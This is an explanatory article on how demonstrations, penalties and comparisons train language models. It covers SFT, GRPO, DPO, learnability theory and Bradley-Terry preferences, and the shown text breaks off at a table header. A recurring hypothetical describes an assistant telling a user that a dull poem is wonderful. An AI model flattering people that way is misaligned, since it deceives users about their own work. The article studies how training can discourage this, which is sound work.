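# What negative and comparative feedback adds to demonstrations in training language models

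## How do demonstrations, comparisons and penalties each train a model?

Negative feedback is a judgement that a response is wrong, and comparative feedback is a judgement that one response is worse than another. A demonstration is an example response for the model to imitate. Developers of chat assistants use both demonstrations and feedback, though feedback usually takes more computing and engineering. Whether it is worth the extra resources depends on what it adds that more or better demonstrations would not.

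### The model as a policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and whatever part of the response already exists, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response, $y_t$ for its token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before that. The probability of the whole response is the product of the token probabilities:

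$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The letter $\pi$ comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) treats the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action, whose only effect is to lengthen the text. Because a product of many small numbers is awkward to compute with, practitioners take its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. Training then raises $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for some responses and lowers it for others.

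### The usual order of training

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The result, called a base model, contains a lot of information but does not reliably answer questions. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book) gives an example with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base supplies the name of George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has also been through the later training stages, answers in two sentences and stops.

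Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same prediction training on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good responses. Preference training uses comparisons, in which a person or another model judges one response to a prompt better than another. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own responses, and training adjusts the model based on the numerical reward each response receives. The reward may come from a reward model, a second model trained to score responses, or from a mechanical check, such as comparing a final answer with the known one.

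The proportions of demonstrations, comparisons and RL prompts have changed a good deal. According to the RLHF Book, OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) used about 10,000 demonstrations, a reward model trained on comparisons for 33,000 prompts, and RL on 31,000 prompts. Tülu 3 (2024) used about a million demonstrations and a million preference pairs, followed by RL on only about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes an openly released model that went through these stages in the same order after pretraining on 7.1 trillion tokens.

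Other developers rearrange the stages. DeepSeek trained R1, a model for step-by-step reasoning, with a round of SFT on demonstrations, a large RL run, a second round of SFT on about 800,000 samples and then more RL. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, developers who train models for checkable reasoning or agent work often skip preference training.

### Three objectives

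Each kind of training has a loss, a number that the training procedure makes smaller by changing the parameters in small steps. For SFT the loss is the average negative log-probability of the demonstrations:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over prompts and responses from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. A demonstration adds almost nothing to the loss if the model already gives it a probability near one, and a lot if the model gives it a very low probability. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, writes this objective next to the one for pretraining. The two have the same form, except that SFT counts only the response tokens and takes the prompt as given. Probabilities must add up to one, so raising the demonstration's probability lowers the probability of other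 responses, but the loss does not specify which ones.

Comparisons need a different formula, because each item of data now holds a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. A reward model $r_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$ of its own, gives each response a score, and its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

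The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between zero and one. Here it converts the difference in scores into a probability that the judge prefers $y_w$ (an assumption known as the Bradley-Terry model). The loss on a pair is 0.69 when the scores are equal. It falls to 0.13 if the preferred response scores two points higher than the other, and rises to 2.13 if it scores two points lower. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the loss. Swamy and colleagues observe that this is ordinary logistic regression.

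That loss trains a judge but doesn't change the policy. To train the policy, developers can use the judge's scores as rewards in RL. Alternatively, they can use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. DPO replaces the score in the formula with the policy's log-probability for the response, measured relative to that of a fixed earlier copy of the policy.

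The loss for RL, in its most common form, is the policy-gradient loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\; y\sim \pi_\theta}\left[A(x,y)\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set this formula beside the SFT loss, and the resemblance is close. The prompts still come from a dataset, but $y \sim \pi_\theta$ means that the current policy itself has produced the response. Such a response is called a rollout. The new factor $A(x,y)$ is the advantage, the reward of this response relative to the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. A positive advantage makes the response more probable and a negative one makes it less probable. (The training procedure treats the sampled responses and their advantages as fixed, and differentiates only the log-probability.)

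The most widely known algorithm of this kind for reasoning tasks is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical language model. For each question the policy writes a group of $G$ answers, which earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose that one answer in a group of four is correct and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct answer gets a weight of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64. A single success in such a group would carry a weight of nearly 8, against −0.13 for each failure, so a rare success counts heavily. GRPO also limits how far one batch can move the policy,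 a device that it takes from an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO estimates the expected reward with an additional model about as large as the policy. GRPO saves that expense by using the group average.

Lambert shows that subtracting a constant, such as an average reward, from the rewards for a prompt leaves the expected update unchanged, provided that the responses come from the current policy. It also reduces the noise. Rewards of 1 and 0 therefore push the policy in the same direction, on average, as rewards of +½ and −½. Even without a negative reward, reinforcing the successes lowers the probability of the failures. When the responses come from another source, the constant's effect no longer cancels out, and a negative weight changes even the average update.

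### Two differences between SFT and RL

*DeepSeekMath* writes all of these methods as one expression. Each update is an average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the direction in parameter space that makes a response more probable, multiplied by a coefficient. The methods differ in where the responses come from and how they set the coefficient. In SFT the coefficient is always 1.

The source of the responses separates on-policy from off-policy training. On-policy data are responses from the model in training, as it stands at that moment. Off-policy data come from anywhere else, such as human writers, a stronger model or an older version of the same model. The sign of the coefficient is a separate matter. Some methods only ever raise the probability of the responses they train on, by larger or smaller amounts, while others also apply a negative gradient, an update that lowers the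 probability of a particular response. Shenfeld and colleagues cross these two properties and choose one method for each combination:

| | Positive examples only | Positive and negative examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Off-policy** | SFT | SimPO |
| **On-policy** | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |

In 1–0 Reinforce, the model samples its own answers, and the coefficient is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. This is the same as SFT on the model's own correct answers. SimPO, a relative of DPO, uses a pairwise loss that raises the log-probability of one response relative to that of another. Shenfeld and colleagues gave it the SFT demonstrations as positive examples and another model's wrong answers as negative ones. They chose SimPO because adding the log-probabilities of good responses and subtracting those of bad ones made training unstable.

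*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) had already sorted a dozen or so methods this way, by whether they use on-policy sampling and a negative gradient. In that scheme, PPO belongs with GRPO, and DPO belongs in the same cell as SimPO above. The paper also lists Pref-FT, which discards the rejected response from each comparison and runs SFT on the preferred one, so it belongs in the same cell as SFT. A method that starts with comparative data therefore doesn't necessarily use the comparison in training.

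The table makes the distinction between its rows look sharper than it is. Preference pairs often consist of two samples from the SFT model, so they are on-policy when DPO begins and become less so as the policy changes. PPO may take several steps on one batch of rollouts, so by the last step the policy differs slightly from the one that generated them. On-policy responses may also be scored using old judgements. As Tajwar and colleagues point out, a reward model that scores new rollouts has learned from a fixed set of old comparisons.

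### Covering the data or settling on part of it

Which distribution supplies the samples also affects what a model does when it cannot match its target exactly. The standard measure of mismatch is KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions by averaging the logarithm of the ratio between them. The average has to run over samples from one of the two, and the choice matters. With $q$ for the target and $\pi$ for the policy,

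$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\log \frac{q(y)}{\pi(y)}\right], \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}\right]$$

The forward divergence, on the left, averages over the target's responses and measures how much less probability the policy gives them than the target does. The reverse divergence, on the right, averages over the policy's own responses and measures how much more probability the policy gives them than the target does.

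A prompt might have two good answers, to which the target gives a probability of one half each, and one bad answer, to which it gives zero. A policy that always gives the first good answer has an infinite forward divergence because it never gives the second, but its reverse divergence is only 0.69. A policy that gives each of the three answers a third of the time has a forward divergence of 0.41, but its reverse divergence is infinite because it sometimes gives the bad answer. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators, states the general rule that the forward divergence penalizes any omission without bound, while an answer that the policy never gives contributes exactly zero to the reverse divergence. Both divergences reach their minimum of zero when the policy matches the target exactly.

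Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) minimises the forward KL divergence from the data distribution $q$ to the policy $\pi$, which is the average of $\log(q/\pi)$ over the data. This is the sum of the average of $\log q$, which doesn't depend on the model's parameters, and the average of $-\log \pi$, which is the SFT loss. Because $-\log \pi$ is large for any demonstration the policy considers unlikely, SFT pushes the model to cover every demonstration, including mediocre ones.

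RL corresponds to the reverse divergence when developers add a penalty for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before RL. The objective is then the average reward minus $\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course based on the textbook, rearranges the terms and finds that maximising this is the same as minimising the reverse divergence to the target

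$$\pi_\star(y \mid x) \;\propto\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

which is the reference model with each response scaled up according to its reward (the sign $\propto$ means "proportional to": a constant for each prompt makes the probabilities add up to one). The policy can do well by this measure while it neglects some of the good responses. The equivalence is exact only with the penalty in place, and the lecture notes that several recipes of 2026, among them those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have dropped it. Without it, a reward of 1 for any correct answer gives the policy no reason to keep more than one way of being correct.

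### What a reward might add

Replacing SFT with GRPO makes three changes at once. The model trains on responses it sampled itself instead of demonstrations, some responses get negative weight in the loss, and a judge scores the responses. If the model improves, any of these changes could have contributed.

Penalties and comparisons add information that demonstrations lack. A penalty puts a negative weight on a particular bad response, whereas supervised fine-tuning (SFT) only takes probability from alternatives it doesn't specify. Comparisons and advantages also rank answers by quality. SFT gives every demonstration a weight of 1, so a passable answer counts as much as an excellent one.

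Whether training corrects the model's own errors depends on who wrote the responses. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, argues that on-policy training, which uses the model's own responses, covers the situations that the model actually reaches, including failures that outside data may never contain. For example, a human expert's solution to an algebra problem does not include the slip that the model tends to make in the third line.

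Finally, a reward might let the model discover behaviour that no demonstrator supplied, since training can reinforce any response that scores well. But the model has to produce that response first, because RL "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes" (*What Broke & Why*). In GRPO, if all 64 answers to a question are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

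## Can good examples alone teach a learner what to avoid?

A model that learns only from demonstrations sees no responses marked as wrong, so it has to infer the limits of acceptable behaviour from acceptable examples alone. Learning theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s using formal languages, which are sets of strings, such as all the grammatical sentences of English. The set of all acceptable responses, each paired with its prompt, can also be treated as a formal language. A demonstration is a member of that set, and a response that a judge marks as wrong is a labelled non-member.

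### Gold's game

In 1967 Mark Gold described language learning as a game between a learner and an adversary who share a list of candidate languages. The adversary secretly picks one as the target and reveals its strings one by one, in any order and with repeats allowed. Every string in the target must eventually appear, and no string from outside it ever does. After each string the learner guesses a language from the list, but the adversary never reveals whether the guess was right. The learner succeeds if all its guesses are correct from some point on, which Gold called identification in the limit.

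If a learner guesses too large a language, then in Gold's words, quoted in *Identification of Probabilities* (2017), "the sample will never tell you you're wrong". A simplified version of an example from Kleinberg and Mullainathan's *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), which uses whole numbers in place of strings, shows why. Suppose the possible languages are "all integers" and the endless series "0 and up", "−1 and up", "−2 and up" and so on. If the target is "0 and up" and the learner guesses "all integers", every number in the target also fits the guess, so no example from the target can expose the mistake.

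Always guessing the smallest language that fits the examples avoids the trap, but no strategy works for every language on this list. The adversary shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "0 and up", which it must eventually do because that may be the target. The adversary then shows −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "−1 and up", then shows −2, and so on. Over an infinite game, the adversary shows every integer, so the target was "all integers" and the learner has guessed wrong infinitely often.

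Without "all integers" on the list, the cautious strategy would succeed. Dana Angluin found the general condition in 1980. Each language $L$ on the list must have a tell-tale, which is a finite set of strings from $L$ that is not contained in any smaller listed language inside $L$. "All integers" has no tell-tale, because any finite set of integers also fits "−$s$ and up" for a large enough $s$. Every finite list meets the condition, but many infinite lists fail it, including the list of all regular languages, which are those a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise.

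Labels remove the problem. Suppose the adversary goes through all possible strings and labels each as inside or outside the target. The learner can then guess the first language on the list that agrees with every label so far. Any wrong language before the target differs from it on some string, so the label on that string will eventually rule it out. Only finitely many languages come before the target, so the learner reaches it and stays there. In the example, the single label "−1 is outside" rules out everything except "0 and up". Gold proved that labels make every countable list identifiable, where a countable list is one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

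The label has to identify which string is wrong. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, study a learner that sees pairs of strings and knows only that one string in each pair belongs to the target language. If the two candidate languages share no strings, a single positive example identifies the target, but an endless series of pairs with one string from each language fits both candidates equally well. Li and colleagues note that a directional comparison, such as "this one is better", is a different kind of signal.

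### Valid output without knowing the rule

A language model only has to produce acceptable text, not name the language it has learned. Kleinberg and Mullainathan therefore changed the goal of Gold's game. After each example, the learner outputs a string it has not yet seen, and it succeeds if, from some point on, all its outputs belong to the target language. They proved that one algorithm succeeds on every countable list of candidate languages, using positive examples only. The theorem assumes that every language is infinite and that the algorithm can check whether a given string belongs to a given candidate. As in Gold's game, every string in the target must eventually appear among the examples.

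The integer example shows why this is easier. A learner that always outputs some positive number it hasn't seen is right whichever language is the target. The general algorithm keeps a sequence of candidate languages that fit the examples and moves to smaller ones as the examples accumulate. Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge that the outputs may come from an ever narrower part of the target. In an extreme case, a model could avoid all false statements by writing only "I am a language model".

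*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) examines whether a learner can produce only valid strings and also have full breadth, meaning that it can produce every string in the target that has not already appeared. The examples are drawn at random from an unknown distribution that gives every string in the target some probability. If the list of candidate targets is not identifiable from such examples, no generator in a large class achieves both goals. The class covers any generator for which a program can decide whether a given string is a possible output, including models that write one token at a time. Allowing the generator to miss a finite number of strings doesn't help if its set of possible outputs eventually stops changing. If the learner also sees strings labelled as outside the target, it can achieve both goals for every countable list.

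This result concerns which strings a model can output, regardless of how often it would output them. An ordinary language model gives every string a nonzero probability, unless the sampling procedure cuts off unlikely tokens. Without such a cutoff, the model counts as having full breadth and as producing invalid text, however rarely that text would appear.

A learner can also avoid errors more easily if it has to cover only part of the target. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026), Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang report that an algorithm by Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei eventually makes no errors on any countable list and still covers half of the target, measured over longer and longer stretches of the target's strings in a fixed order. No algorithm can guarantee more, because it is not allowed to repeat the adversary's examples, which can make up the other half. So positive examples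 can support valid output over much of the target, though generally not all of it.

### Checking a model with good examples

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a detector given only true statements as examples can determine whether a finished model produces falsehoods. The paper treats each language on the list as a possible world, and the language's strings as the statements that are true in that world. The detector receives true statements one at a time and can check whether the model is able to produce any particular statement. It must eventually settle on whether everything the model can produce is true, and not change its answer after that. Karbasi and colleagues proved that such a detector exists exactly when the list is identifiable.

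The proof shows that a learner that has identified the true language can detect any falsehood by comparing the model's possible outputs with that language, string by string. It also shows that a learner with a working detector can identify the language by treating each candidate language as though it were a model's output. The examples rule out every candidate that lacks a true statement, and the detector rules out every candidate that contains a false one, leaving only the true language.

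When the detector also receives labelled falsehoods, one simple rule works for every countable list. The detector reports a hallucination as soon as it finds a statement labelled "false" that the model can produce. The rule does not use any other labels, so judgements of the model's own errors would be enough.

Karbasi and colleagues take the theorem as support for training with human feedback, but its assumptions are much stronger than anything feedback provides. It assumes that every possible statement eventually gets a label, that every label is correct, and that every statement is plainly true or false. It also leaves out prompts. In practice, a few thousand human judgements cover only a tiny part of the possible statements, so a language model that has passed every check so far may still produce a falsehood that nobody has labelled.

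### Evidence from absence

Gold's learner takes each example only as proof that a response is allowed, and ignores how often responses occur. A learner that works with probabilities can do better, because a strict rule and a permissive rule predict different frequencies. Suppose the permissive rule allows twice as many responses as the strict one, and each rule spreads its probability evenly over what it allows. Any example that fits the strict rule is then twice as likely under it. After 20 such examples, the data are about a million times as likely under the strict rule as under the permissive one. The absence of the other responses is evidence against the permissive rule, even though nobody labelled them as wrong.

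This is indirect negative evidence, and supervised fine-tuning supplies it too, by lowering the total probability of alternatives to the demonstrated responses. People learn in a similar way. *Unsupervised Language Acquisition*, a thesis on learning grammar from text, points out that we know there are no three-legged animals without having seen any negative examples.

Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2013), in *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered*, give the most complete version of the argument. English allows "He's taller than she is" but not "He is taller than she's". A child who believes that "is" can always contract will never hear a sentence that contradicts the belief. Hsu and colleagues consider a learner that prefers the shortest combined description of the grammar and the sentences encoded with it. The best code uses $\log_2(1/p)$ bits for a sentence of probability $p$.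 A grammar with the restriction takes longer to write down, but it assigns no probability to forms that never occur, so it encodes each relevant sentence in slightly fewer bits. If the restriction adds 50 bits to the grammar and saves one bit per relevant sentence, the learner will prefer it after more than 50 such sentences.

They also report a theorem that limits the total amount of overgeneralisation. Let $\Delta_j$ be the probability that the learner gives, at position $j$, to words that could not continue the text grammatically. Averaged over texts from the source, these probabilities satisfy

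$$\sum_{j=1}^{\infty} \langle \Delta_j \rangle \;\le\; \frac{K(\mu)}{\log_e 2}$$

where $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates text with the source's probabilities. The total is finite, so the average probability of an ungrammatical word must fall towards zero. The theorem assumes that some computable process generates the text and that the text contains no errors. It also assumes an ideal learner that weighs every computable hypothesis, which no actual computer can do.

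This does not contradict Gold. The ideal learner's predictions become accurate, but Hsu and colleagues do not claim that it can recover the grammar. Random sampling alone would not be enough for that. As Kalavasis and colleagues explain, Angluin showed in 1988 that if a learner cannot always identify the correct language from a list of candidates, it still cannot do so when the examples are random draws from an unknown distribution. A string may belong to the language and still be so rare that its absence from the examples is not evidence that it is ungrammatical.

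The objection therefore refutes the broad claim that a learner can't discover restrictions from good examples, but it leaves open how quickly the learner discovers them and in which situations. If the shortest program for a language is a million bits long, the bound permits the equivalent of about 1.44 million ungrammatical words and doesn't restrict when they occur. Errors are also averaged over texts from the source, so a context that the source almost never produces adds almost nothing to the total, however badly the learner behaves there.

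### Rare situations and finite samples

The absence of a response from the demonstrations is informative only if the response had enough chances to appear. Suppose a rule that permits an unwanted response would produce it in 10% of the situations where it is possible. After 30 such situations without the response, the learner has fairly good evidence against the rule, because the probability of seeing none would be only about 4% if the rule were true. After five situations, that probability is 59%, so the learner knows very little. If the situation arises once in 10,000 demonstrations, the learner needs about 300,000 demonstrations to see 30 cases.

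In 2010, Anne Hsu and Nick Chater calculated how much adult speech and writing an ideal learner would need to discover various restrictions in English. The estimates ranged from a few months of exposure to more than a lifetime. Hsu and colleagues describe a later test of 15 constructions with 200 native speakers. People distinguished the right form from the wrong one more sharply when the restriction was easier to learn according to the calculation (a correlation of 0.67).

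Rare facts cause a similar problem. Kalavasis and colleagues summarise a bound by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala for calibrated models, meaning models whose probabilities match actual frequencies. Under certain assumptions about the data, the rate of false output is at least the share of facts that appear only once in training, minus a term for miscalibration and a term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the sample size. If a fifth of the facts in 10,000 examples appear only once, a perfectly calibrated model makes false statements at least 19% of the time.

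The limit theorems do not help with such numbers. Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026) observe in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* that a generator could produce invalid output for a million steps and still count as successful. Even with only two candidate languages, a learner may never be sure which is correct. If the candidates are "all strings" and "strings of even length", the learner can guess the second until a string of odd length appears. It will eventually be right, but no number of even-length strings proves that the next one will be even too (the example is Kleinberg and Mullainathan's). One string of odd length, labelled valid or invalid, would settle the question.

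A learner can still make few errors even if the last one comes late. For a finite list of $N$ languages, Kleinberg and colleagues give an algorithm that produces at most $\log_2 N$ invalid strings, or nine for a list of 1,000, again using only positive examples. Gold's theorem about labels is also a limit theorem, and it gives no bound on how many labels a learner needs.

Researchers dispute whether children can learn grammar from positive examples alone, as *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) notes. Caregivers seldom correct grammar explicitly, but they do ask "what?" when they don't understand. In *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026) trained small language models on speech addressed to children, then used RL with rewards modelled on caregivers' reactions. With at least a million words of initial training,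 rewards based on requests for clarification raised the estimated probability of a grammatical utterance by 3 to 5 percentage points, and rewards based on caregivers' reuse of the child's sentence structure raised it by 6 to 8. Rewards based on warmth or on staying with the child's topic lowered it, so additional training alone was not enough to improve grammar.

None of these rewards reliably improved the models' scores on tests that pair a grammatical sentence with a slightly different ungrammatical one. The models may have produced fewer errors without learning more general rules. An idealised reward that directly targeted grammatical errors improved both measures, which suggests the weak results came partly from noise in the caregivers' signals.

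The same limits apply to behaviour. Suppose a developer fine-tunes an assistant on a thousand honest answers and wants to know whether it will tell a user that a dull poem is wonderful. At least two rules fit the demonstrations. A strict rule forbids all falsehoods, while a lenient one allows them only to spare someone's feelings. If none of the prompts offers an occasion for a polite falsehood, both rules produce the same answers, so the examples cannot show which one the developer intended. If 20 prompts do offer one, and the lenient rule would produce a falsehood half the time, the probability of 20 honest answers under that rule is about one in a million. With only two such prompts, the probability is one in four, and the other 998 answers don't help to distinguish the rules.

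A behavior may be missing from the examples and still be acceptable. A thousand example answers may not include a limerick, for instance, even if the developer has nothing against limericks. *Identification of Probabilities* raises this difficulty for children, who have to work out which of the things missing from their examples are wrong. When a judge marks a flattering answer as wrong, the learner no longer has to guess about that answer.

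More demonstrations could also do this, if they include honest comments on bad poems or an answer in which the assistant explains that it doesn't flatter people about their work. The strings in Gold's game include no such explanations, so the theorem doesn't count against this method. But the developer has to anticipate the situation to write the demonstration, whereas a judge can respond after the model produces the falsehood.

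## What does a comparison say that a demonstration does not?

A judge comparing two answers to the same prompt only has to decide which is better, even if both are good or both are bad. To mark a flattering answer as wrong, the judge would have to decide how much flattery is too much. Training on comparisons starts by turning the judge's preferences into numbers.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, its reward, and that judges choose between two responses with some randomness. If two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a judge prefers the first is

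$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that scores one point higher wins about 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher wins about 88%. The score difference can also be estimated from judges' preferences. If 73 of 100 judges prefer one response, its estimated lead is one point.

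The judges' inconsistency is therefore useful. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that unlimited comparisons with this kind of noise reveal how much better one option is than another, while noiseless comparisons mainly reveal the order. If every judge always picked the better response, a slight improvement and a huge one would both win 100% of the time. The paper's result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. It also requires many judgements of each pair, so a reward model trained on one judgement per pair has to estimate the size of each difference by pooling similar pairs.

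### How DPO learns from a pair

The derivation of DPO starts from the optimal policy for RL with a KL penalty, $\pi_r$, which is the reference model reweighted by $e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$ and divided by a constant $Z(x)$ for each prompt. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, avoided this by writing the reward in terms of the policy:

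$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so they have the same $Z(x)$, and it drops out when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. What remains for each response is the policy's implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$. This is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, so it is positive if training has made the response more probable. The DPO loss is then

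$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

In theory it has the same optimum as training a reward model on the pairs and then running RL. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

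Training moves against the gradient, so each step pushes the preferred response's probability up and the rejected one's down. The factor in front sets the size of this push. Both implicit rewards are zero when training starts from the reference model, so the factor is 0.5 for every pair. It rises to 0.95 if the rejected response's implicit reward is higher by three, and falls to 0.05 if the preferred response's is higher by three. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight the model could degenerate.

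With $\beta = 0.1$, a three-point lead in implicit reward requires the ratio between the two responses' probabilities to grow by a factor of $e^{30}$, or about ten trillion. If each response has 300 tokens, a change of about 5% in each token's probability is enough. Because the lead is measured relative to the reference model, a policy that started out strongly favouring the rejected response can rank the pair correctly by implicit reward and still be more likely to write the rejected response.

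### Two kinds of choice

Demonstrations and comparisons can both be treated as choices. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose this for robots that learn from people. A person picks an option $c$ from a set $\mathcal{C}$, and better options are more likely:

$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{e^{\lambda r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\lambda r(c')}}$$

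The number $\lambda$ measures how reliably the person picks the best option. In a comparison, $\mathcal{C}$ contains the two items shown, and the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model when $\lambda = 1$. In a demonstration, $\mathcal{C}$ contains everything the demonstrator could have produced.

Jeon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that has to reach a goal on the far side of a rug. If a person says they prefer a path around the rug to a path over it, the robot learns that crossing the rug is bad but nothing about the goal, because both paths end there. If the person instead demonstrates the path around the rug, the robot can also infer that the goal is good, since the person could have stopped anywhere else. In this example, one demonstration rules out more reward functions than one comparison.

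That advantage depends on knowing what the demonstrator could have done. Jeon and colleagues warn that the learner may get this hidden set of options wrong. Someone who submits an ordinary poem may have been unable to write a better one, but a learner that treats it as a free choice from all possible poems will infer that ordinary poems are close to ideal. SFT in effect assumes such a free choice. If the policy's log-probabilities stand in for $\lambda r$, the SFT loss is the negative log-probability of choosing the demonstration from all possible responses. A comparison does not require this assumption, because the developer knows both options.

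Demonstrations and comparisons would carry the same information if writers produced each response with a frequency proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is the response's reward. The ratio of two responses' frequencies would then reveal their difference in reward, as repeated comparisons do. But no real dataset contains the same long response often enough to estimate its frequency. And a demonstrator who always writes the single best response reveals nothing about how the others rank. Skalse and colleagues prove that demonstrations of optimal behaviour leave the reward more ambiguous than almost any other source they examined.

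### What cancels within a pair

A judge can rank responses that the judge could not have written, because both options are given. For example, a reader who has never managed to write a sonnet can still prefer one sonnet to another. Rafailov and colleagues note that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. A judge can also rank two failures, even when neither is fit to imitate. A proof with a sign error in its last line, for instance, is clearly better than one that assumes its own conclusion.

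Comparisons also remove whatever the two responses have in common. Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of features such as accuracy, politeness and length, with weight $w_k$ on feature $f_k$. The difference in reward is

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \sum_k w_k\,\big(f_k(y_1) - f_k(y_2)\big)$$

and any feature with the same value in both responses contributes zero. The DPO gradient has a similar property. If the preferred response is "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and the rejected one is "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the first five words add identical terms to both log-probabilities, and those terms cancel. The update acts on the choice between the two cities, whereas SFT on the first sentence would raise the probability of every word in it.

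A matched pair of replies isolates one feature. For example, two replies to a dull poem might have the same length, tone and layout, but one praises the rhymes and the other calls them forced. A preference for the second is evidence about honesty and little else. Used as a demonstration, the second reply would also teach its length, tone and layout.

In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) built pairs of this kind automatically. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model being trained, wrote an answer, and the stronger GPT-4 Turbo revised it as little as possible. In one case, the answer said that two of the five restaurants in a table were in Paris, and the revision changed the number to three but kept the outline. The researchers compared these pairs with three other datasets built on the same 32,000 prompts. In one of these, GPT-4 Turbo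 wrote the preferred answer from scratch, which let them separate the benefit of a close match from the benefit of a stronger author. The revisions gave the best results, and the researchers attribute most of the gain to the closer contrast.

### Weak responses in useful pairs

If only the difference between two responses matters, a model should be able to improve by training on a pair of mediocre ones. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) tested this by running SFT and DPO on the same responses. Its most tightly controlled experiment defined quality as the number of sections with bold headings. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct produced 5.9 such sections per response, more than any training response in the table below.

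| Training | Preferred response | Rejected response | Sections after training |
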